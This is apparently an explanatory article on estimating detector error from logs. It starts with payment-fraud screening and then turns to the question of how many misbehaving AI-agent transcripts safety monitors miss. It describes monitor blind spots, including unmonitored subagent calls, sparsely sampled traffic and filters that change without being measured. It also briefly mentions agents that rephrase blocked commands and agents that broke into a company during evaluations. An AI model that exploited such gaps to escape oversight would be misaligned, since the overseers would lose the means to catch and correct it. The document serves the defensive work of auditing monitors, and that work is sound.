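Let $\pi_k$ be the recorded probability that charge $k$ would go through, $S$ the set of charges that did, and $y_k$ equal to 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. For any detector, old or new, let $d_k$ be 1 if it would block the charge and 0 if it would not. The estimates are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{k \in S} d_k\, y_k/\pi_k}{\sum_{k \in S} d_k/\pi_k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{k \in S} d_k\, y_k/\pi_k}{\sum_{k \in S} y_k/\pi_k}.$$

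Each sum is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of a total, and the ratios approach the true values as the log grows. The probability $\pi_k$ comes from the model in force when the charge arrived, and $d_k$ comes from the detector under test. The model and the detector don't have to agree on which charges look risky. As long as every charge had a positive probability, the processor can evaluate any later model or threshold on the same log. Pooling across versions would require rerunning the old models, but this method doesn't, because the log already contains each charge's own probability.

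A log with shifting thresholds supports far fewer comparisons. Suppose a processor has blocked charges scoring above 50 in some months and above 70 in others, and a new model would have blocked 1,000 of its past charges. The old model scored 700 of these at 70 or less, and pooling the months gives an estimate of 500 frauds among them. The other 300 scored above 70, so the processor blocked them all and has no labels for them. The new model's precision could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. If the processor had let through a random one in twenty of those 300, it would have about 15 labels. If 12 of the 15 were frauds, it would estimate 240 frauds among the 300 and a precision of 74%.

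Companies often compare two models by giving each a share of live payments. Manapat points out that a company can use a randomized log to test any number of models without running a new trial for each. This is more useful when training is fast. Stripe's *How we built it* (2023) reports that a redesign cut training time to under two hours, so engineers could run several experiments a day. Testing each model live would mean waiting weeks or months for disputes. As with audit labels, the processor should still set aside some of the charges for a final test.

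The idea is older than Stripe's talks. *Software and Methods for Risk and Fraud Mitigation* (2012), a patent application, describes a random control group of payments that a network authorizes even if its fraud rules would decline them. The network can then test active and inactive rules on this group, and switch a rule on or off according to how often the payments it would have declined were fraudulent.

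Excluding payments from the random sample can bring back zero selection probabilities. The patent application allows the network to remove payments with known links to fraud before it draws the control group. *Control traffic*, from the payment company Adyen, describes a similar random sample that leaves out payments of €2,000 or more, cards refused several times in a row, anything on a merchant's block or trust lists, and payments from high-risk countries. These exclusions limit losses, but an excluded payment that the risk rules block has no chance of going through. A merchant could not use this sample to find out whether its rules block too many honest buyers who spend €3,000.

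### Rare charges with very large weights

Stripe's precision and recall figures jumped around when it tracked them over a rolling 90-day window. Manapat traced this to charges with very high scores. If the system lets through one in 10,000 charges that score 100, each one it lets through has a weight of 10,000, so the figures change sharply when such a charge enters or leaves the window.

Suppose a window has 10,000 charges that score above 50, of which 2,000 score exactly 100 and are all fraudulent. The other 8,000 include 6,000 frauds, and another 1,000 frauds score below the threshold. The true precision is 80% and the true recall is 89%. In about four windows out of five, none of the 2,000 goes through, and the processor estimates a precision of 75% and a recall of 86%, even if it estimates everything else perfectly. When one goes through, it estimates a precision of 89% and a recall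 of 94%.

If one in 100 of these charges went through, the precision estimate would typically be off by about one percentage point. About 20 of these frauds would go through per window, compared with one every five windows.

The difference estimator can reduce this problem by starting from the model's predicted total and correcting it with randomly sampled labels. Manapat argues that there is little to learn from a charge that is almost certainly fraudulent, and this estimator, unlike a plain weighted count, uses that near-certainty. If the model predicts a 99% fraud risk for each of the 2,000 charges, the estimate starts at 1,980 frauds. A fraudulent charge that goes through then adds only (1 − 0.99) × 10,000 = 100. A legitimate one would subtract 9,900, so the estimate would still be unstable if the model were often wrong at high scores.

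It may be worth accepting some bias in training to avoid such weights. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) notes that removing all the selection bias can increase the variance so much that the model performs worse on new cases. How best to balance bias and variance here was still an open problem in 2021.

### Repeated attempts by the same person

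A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. If each attempt that would otherwise be blocked has an independent 5% chance of being let through, at least one of the ten succeeds about 40% of the time. The fraudster may stop after a success, so the number of attempts in the log depends on the random draws. Later scores may depend on them too, because the model uses the number of recent refusals on the card as an input. Counting each attempt as a separate case would then misrepresent what would happen without blocking.

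Manapat recommends making one random decision per payment session, which lets through either all of its charges or none. The session is then the independent unit, and the error estimate has to reflect that. If each decision has a 5% probability of letting charges through, the estimated number of frauds among 100 independent fraudulent charges has a standard deviation of 44. If the 100 charges come from ten sessions of ten, the standard deviation is 138. Manapat suggests estimating errors by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on random resamples of the log. Here the resamples should draw whole sessions.

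AI outputs can depend on each other in the same way. An agent whose command is blocked may rephrase it and try again, and an early mistake in a conversation can lead to several later ones. In that case, an operator should select whole tasks or conversations at random, even if experts label each output separately.

### An old log and a new kind of fraud

A randomized log remains a fair sample of the charges that arrived while the processor was collecting it. Tax and colleagues explain that blocked fraudsters tend to change their attack until it works, so a new model may alter the fraud it faces. Even an update to another detector can make a log out of date. Better login checks on a website, for example, stop some fraudsters before they reach the payment page, and those who remain may behave differently.

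Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past labels cannot guarantee the current error rate without some assumption about how fast it changes. Deng's method therefore adds an allowance for the average age of the labels. Suppose a processor wants fraud to stay below 1% of automatically approved charges and assumes that the rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a month. If its labels are four months old on average, the rate they establish must be below 0.6%. By the rule of three, this takes 500 labels with no fraud, compared with 300 if no allowance were needed. If the labels are ten months old on average, the allowance equals the entire 1% limit, so no number of labels is enough.

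Deng also simulated random audits on three financial-crime datasets. With no allowance for drift, the results could justify automating 67% to 84% of decisions. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually added more work than automation saved.

### What the sample costs

Tax and colleagues describe control groups as common in online commerce but expensive, because the company deliberately lets fraud through. In Manapat's example, the 5% sample lets through 4,000 frauds. At an average of $50 each, the company would lose $200,000, although 1,000 legitimate buyers could also complete their purchases. The estimate of 80,000 blocked frauds would have a standard deviation of about 1,200. A budget of $10,000 would cover only 200 frauds, so the system could let through one in 400 of the charges it would otherwise block. The standard deviation would then be nearly five times as large,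 at about 5,700.

Merchants normally bear the loss from disputed charges, so a processor also has to decide who pays for the fraud it lets through on purpose.

Sampling AI outputs is often safer because an expert can read a blocked or unflagged output without releasing it. But some actions reveal their harm only after they run, and letting an agent carry out a random share of the actions its monitor would block could cause much more damage than a disputed purchase. An operator would need to test such actions in an environment that resembles the real one, and the quality of the labels would depend on how closely the two match.

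## AI outputs reviewed under three detector versions

AI companies also use constructed cases to estimate what their monitors miss. At OpenAI and Anthropic, AI monitors read transcripts of the company's internal agents, and people review some of the flagged transcripts. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. In an April 2026 document on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that one monitor flagged 72% of a set of synthetic reasoning traces, and that another flagged almost none of the attacks that used a human tester's best strategy. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of coding trajectories in five months and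 flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. GovAI objects that this result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

None of these accounts describes people reviewing a random sample of the transcripts that the monitors passed, although either company might do so without publishing it. None of the five recommendations in GovAI's summary includes such a sample either. They concern the share of outputs that companies monitor, what happens to synthetic attacks, how realistic those attacks are, and how long it takes to detect one. GovAI knows of no other company that has published information about this kind of monitoring.

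### A log with three thresholds

Because the following log is constructed, each estimate can be compared with the true number of failures. A system produces 400,000 outputs over three periods, and the same model scores all of them. The flag threshold is 0.9 for the first 100,000 outputs, 0.7 for the next 100,000 and 0.8 for the last 200,000. Experts review every output at or above the threshold. The mix of scores and the failure rate at each score stay the same throughout.

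| Score | Outputs | Failure rate | Periods with reviews | Pooled selection probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | 4,000 | 40% | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 8,000 | 10% | 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 16,000 | 3% | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Below 0.7 | 372,000 | 0.1% | None | 0 | None |

An output that scores 0.85 is above the threshold in periods 2 and 3. Those periods account for 300,000 of the 400,000 outputs, so its pooled selection probability is 0.75.

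The experts review 14,000 outputs and find these failures:

| Score | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total found | Weighted estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | No reviews | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | No reviews | 120 | No reviews | 120 | 480 | 480 |
| Below 0.7 | No reviews | No reviews | No reviews | 0 | 0 | 372 |
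| All scores | 400 | 720 | 1,200 | 2,320 | 2,880 | 3,252 |

Nobody read 932 of the failures. Weighting accounts for 560 of them but leaves out the 372 that scored below 0.7. The scores show that 93% of the outputs fall below 0.7, but nothing in the log shows how many of those outputs are failures.

The usual error calculation makes the estimate of 2,880 look more reliable than it is. If the outputs had arrived in random order, the standard error would be about 41 and the 95% interval roughly 2,800 to 2,960. The true total is nine standard errors above the estimate. Period 2, which had the lowest threshold, gives the same estimate on its own, but with a standard error of about 93.

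The missing failures also make each threshold look better than it is:

| Threshold | Share of failures caught, using the pooled estimate | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 56% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 89% |

The comparison between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 is still sound: the lower one adds 16,000 reviews and finds 480 more failures.

### Adding a random sample below 0.7

The operator can still sample the unread outputs from all three periods. If each output scoring below 0.7 has an independent 1% chance of review, the experts read about 3,720 more outputs and find about 3.7 failures. Each failure found has a weight of 100, so the estimated number of failures below 0.7 averages 372, with a standard error of about 192.

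The standard error for the total number of failures is about 196, or 6% of the true total, which is probably fine. But the relative error is 52% for the number of failures that a threshold of 0.7 misses. This error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of such failures in the sample, so reducing it to 20% would require 25 of them. At one per thousand outputs, the experts would have to review about 25,000 outputs, far more than the 14,000 they have already reviewed.

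Even a rough sample can support a useful limit. If the experts find four failures among the 3,720 outputs, the 95% upper limit is about 915 failures below 0.7. If the pooled estimate of 2,880 is also correct, a threshold of 0.7 catches at least 76% of all failures. Before the sample, the log was compatible with a share below 1%.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps only a little. Suppose 12,000 of the 372,000 outputs score between 0.6 and 0.7 and contain 120 of the 372 failures. The best division of 3,720 reviews assigns about 420 to those outputs and 3,300 to the rest, which lowers the standard error only from 192 to 175. Most of the error comes from the other 252 failures, which are spread thinly over 360,000 outputs.

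*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar shortage of failures in a real study. The researchers used an AI scanner to look for violations in transcripts from several benchmarks. People then checked both flagged and unflagged transcripts, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark, because a simple random sample would have contained few true violations. The researchers still struggled to reach their target of 100 verified violations, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity had wide confidence intervals.

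Random human review is ineffective for very rare failures, which is a good argument for synthetic attacks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people review about 50. If those people instead read 50 random unflagged transcripts a week for a year and found nothing wrong, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 0.12% on the failure rate. The flag rate implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so this limit would still allow at least 58,000 failures every week.

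A company worried about one act of sabotage in ten million transcripts therefore has to write its own examples. The catch rate on those examples applies only to real attacks that resemble them, and it doesn't measure how often agents do things nobody thought to include. Random review is much more practical for common failures. Dishonesty may be one of these, since Anthropic says its pipeline found several instances that had not otherwise been discovered.

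Anthropic uses random sampling to choose which traffic a monitor checks. One monitor covers a random 25% of certain tool calls from the most common agent software, 0.2% of other traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. A tool call with a 25% chance of reaching this monitor still has zero probability of selection for human review (0.25 × 0) if no monitor flags it.

The sampling rates still affect what the monitor can catch. If the draws are independent, the monitor has a 94% chance of seeing at least one call in a transcript with ten tool calls at a sampling rate of 25%, but only a 2% chance at 0.2%. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about a later report from the company, says that the cyber incidents that led to a higher risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

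Random sampling of this kind can also help compare two monitors. Anthropic's other monitor reads only the agent's own output, and some of what it passes still goes to the monitor that also reads the prompt. Anthropic could use the known sampling rates to estimate how much more the second monitor would flag. It would learn about attacks that both monitors miss only if people also read a random sample of what both had passed.

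### When the failure rate changes

Pooling assumes that the failure rate at each score stays the same. Suppose developers use the labels from period 2 to fix part of the system, and the failure rate for scores between 0.7 and 0.8 falls from 3% to 1% in period 3. That period's 8,000 outputs in the band then contain 80 failures instead of 240, so the band's true total is 320. The pooled estimate is still 480, or 50% too high, because it multiplies the 120 failures from period 2 by four.

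Nobody reviewed that band in period 3, so the experts' labels are the same as before the change. They would also be the same if the failure rate had tripled to 9%. The estimate would then still be 480, but the true total would be 960.

An operator can look for drift only where at least two periods have reviews:

| Score | Possible comparison | Smallest change likely to stand out between periods 2 and 3 | Share of the estimate that depends on no drift |
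|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | All three periods | About 4 percentage points, from 40% | None |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Period 2 with period 3 | About 1.6 percentage points, from 10% | 25% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | None | None | 75% |
| Below 0.7 | None | None | No estimate |

Only one band has reviews in every period, and it doesn't need pooling. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the operator can compare periods 2 and 3 but has to assume that period 1 was similar. Between 0.7 and 0.8, three quarters of the estimate depends on an assumption that the operator cannot test with the labels.

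Changes at higher scores give some indirect evidence about the estimate for the band below. If the failure rate between 0.8 and 0.9 also fell by two thirds, it would drop from 10% to about 3%, which would be clear in 4,000 reviews. The operator would then have good reason to distrust the estimate. Steady rates above 0.8 would be weaker evidence that the estimate still holds, since the fix may affect only lower scores.

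The operator could test the assumption that the failure rate is still 3% by drawing a random sample of 400 of the 8,000 outputs that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 in period 3. The sample would contain about 12 failures if the rate were still 3%, and about four if it had fallen to 1%. At a rate of 3%, the chance of finding four or fewer is less than 1%. The operator can then drop the assumption for that period and use the sample instead, weighting each failure by 20.

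The 1% sample of outputs scoring below 0.7 remains valid under drift, but it is too small to reveal drift in that range because it would contain about one failure from period 1, one from period 2 and two from period 3.

### A retrained detector in period 3

A new scoring model can extend coverage in a way that a new threshold cannot. Suppose the failure rates are constant again, but version 3 is now a retrained detector that ranks outputs differently. Versions 1 and 2 still use the old model with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7, so version 2 flags everything that version 1 flags. The scores of the old and new models are no longer comparable, and an output's pooled selection probability depends on which versions would have flagged it:

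| Versions that would flag the output | Pooled selection probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 only | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 only | 0.25 | 4 |
| None | 0 | None |

An output's pooled selection probability is the share of the 400,000 outputs scored by the versions that would flag it. Version 3 scored 200,000, so an output that only version 3 would flag has a probability of 0.5. Versions 1 and 2 scored 100,000 each, so an output that both would flag but version 3 would not also has a probability of 0.5.

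Suppose version 3 would flag 4,000 of the 372,000 outputs that the old model scored below 0.7, and that these include 150 of the 372 hidden failures. Half of these outputs arrive in period 3, where the experts find 75 failures. Counting each failure twice gives the correct total of 150 and raises the whole estimate from 2,880 to 3,030. The uncovered region now has 368,000 outputs and 222 failures, so covering 1% more of the outputs has accounted for 40% of the hidden failures. The operator can't calculate the 40% from the log, because it depends on the 222 failures still missing.

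Those 75 failures each get a weight of two to account for similar outputs in periods 1 and 2, which had no chance of review. A weight of one would be wrong because experts read everything version 3 flagged only during period 3. Calculating the weights requires each version's decision on every reviewed output, either stored or recomputed.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe detectors built by adding components, each designed to find relevant items that the earlier ones missed. If the combined detector flags every item that any component flags, each new version excludes a subset of what the previous version excluded, even when the components disagree. The operator can then audit what every version excluded with one random sample of the items the first component excluded, as with several thresholds fixed in advance.

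Two versions of Anthropic's monitor each caught cases that the other missed. The older version gave its verdict without reasoning, while its replacement reasons first. The newer version flagged 1% of monitored internal traffic, compared with 0.3% for the older one. It also flagged every transcript in a synthetic set of dangerous behaviour, up from 92%. But of seven internal transcripts that staff had selected for reckless behaviour or security risks, the older version flagged six and the newer one five.

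A record of detector versions needs to include every rule that decides what people read, not only the monitor. Anthropic passes flagged transcripts through a second stage of filtering, which for one monitor removes 95% of the flags and then surfaces about 30 transcript summaries a week. The company regularly updates these filters without measuring the effect on recall. Each update creates a new detector version for the purpose of pooling, so anyone pooling the labels would need the old filters as well as the old monitors.

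### When earlier labels train the new detector

Developers normally train a new detector on the labels they already have. This breaks a condition that Strehl and colleagues set for pooling, that the rules not depend on the data being evaluated. A detector may have memorised outputs from its training data, so its decisions on them are a poor guide to what it would do with similar outputs.

In period 2, the old model scored 120 failures between 0.7 and 0.8, and the experts found all of them. Suppose the new model flags 60% of such failures when it was not trained on them and 90% when it was. Version 2 would have flagged every failure in this band, so each has a pooled selection probability of 0.75 if version 3 would also flag it and 0.25 if it would not.

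| Failures found by experts | If the model had not seen the period 2 labels | If the model was trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Period 2, version 3 would also flag | 72, each with a weight of 1.33 | 108, each with a weight of 1.33 |
| Period 2, version 3 would not flag | 48, each with a weight of 4 | 12, each with a weight of 4 |
| Period 3, version 3 did flag | 144, each with a weight of 1.33 | 144, each with a weight of 1.33 |
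| Estimated total | 480 | 384 |

Training on the labels lowers the estimate by 20%, although the failures and the experts' findings are the same in both columns. The model's performance on familiar outputs suggests that version 3 would have caught 90% of such failures in period 3, but it caught only 60%. The estimate therefore gives too little weight to 36 of the failures from period 2, which have to represent the failures that version 3 missed.

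The operator can reduce this error by dividing the labelled outputs into, say, five parts and training five copies of the new model, each without one of the parts. The operator then runs each output through the copy that was not trained on it to decide whether version 3 would have flagged it. The copies have less training data than version 3 and will sometimes flag different outputs, so the probabilities are approximate.

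Even with held-out copies, the rule in period 3 depends on the earlier labels, because a chance cluster of one kind of failure in period 2 can shape version 3 without the model memorising anything. Developers may also use the same labels to repair the system, which causes drift in the kinds of failure that the labels describe. If they retrained the detector because a new kind of failure had appeared, the outputs were probably already different when period 3 began.

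The safest alternative is to split the log where the model changed, as physicists do when they redefine a trigger. The operator can pool periods 1 and 2, which share a scoring model, to estimate how many of the first 200,000 outputs were failures with old scores of at least 0.7. For period 3, the operator reports only what version 3 flagged. This keeps the new model's decisions on its own training data from affecting the result.

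### Deciding whether an existing log is enough

An operator with a log from several detector versions can work through the following steps in order.

1. **Define the outputs that the question covers.** In the constructed log, the number of false alarms at a threshold of 0.8 depends only on outputs that score at least 0.8. The number of missed failures depends on all 400,000 outputs.

2. **List every detector version and look for outputs that none of them scored.** The list should include filters and any rule about which traffic to monitor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, give several examples of such gaps. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic was outside its monitoring, but its monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. At Anthropic, the evaluation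 organisation METR found that the monitoring missed every call to a subagent, which is a helper that another agent starts. Outputs like these belong to the uncovered region, whatever score they would have received. Coverage also changes over time: Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

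3. **Find each version's decision on every reviewed output, then calculate the pooled selection probabilities.** If an old version no longer runs and nobody stored its decisions, split the log at that point. If nobody knows which version was in force, leave that period out of the pooling.

4. **Check whether the question extends into the uncovered region.** If it does, see whether the known failures already settle the decision. An operator who has promised to suspend the system at a failure rate above 0.5% needs no weighting in the constructed log, because the experts found 2,320 failures in 400,000 outputs, or 0.58%. An operator who has to show that the rate is below 1% cannot do so from the existing labels and needs a random sample from the uncovered region, as in step 7.

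5. **Test for drift within the covered region.** Compare failure rates wherever two or more periods have reviews of the same kind of output. Where only one period has them, either sample stored outputs from the other periods or restrict the conclusion to the period with labels.

6. **Find out why each version replaced the one before.** A threshold that moved because a reviewer went on leave is a good candidate for pooling. If the threshold moved because failures had become more common, treat the pooled estimate with suspicion even if the available drift checks look fine. If developers trained the new version on labels from the log, use held-out copies or analyse the models separately.

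7. **Draw a random sample wherever the labels cannot answer the question.** Choose its size from the precision that the decision requires, and record each output's selection probability. Searching the stored outputs again with a better detector is useful but does not replace this sample. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that flagged 9.2 million stored transcripts for closer review and uncovered a January incident in August. The other 472 million had no chance of that closer review, so the search alone cannot show how many incidents it missed. Sampling them is possible only while the transcripts exist, so an operator who deletes unflagged outputs after 30 days has to draw the sample before then.
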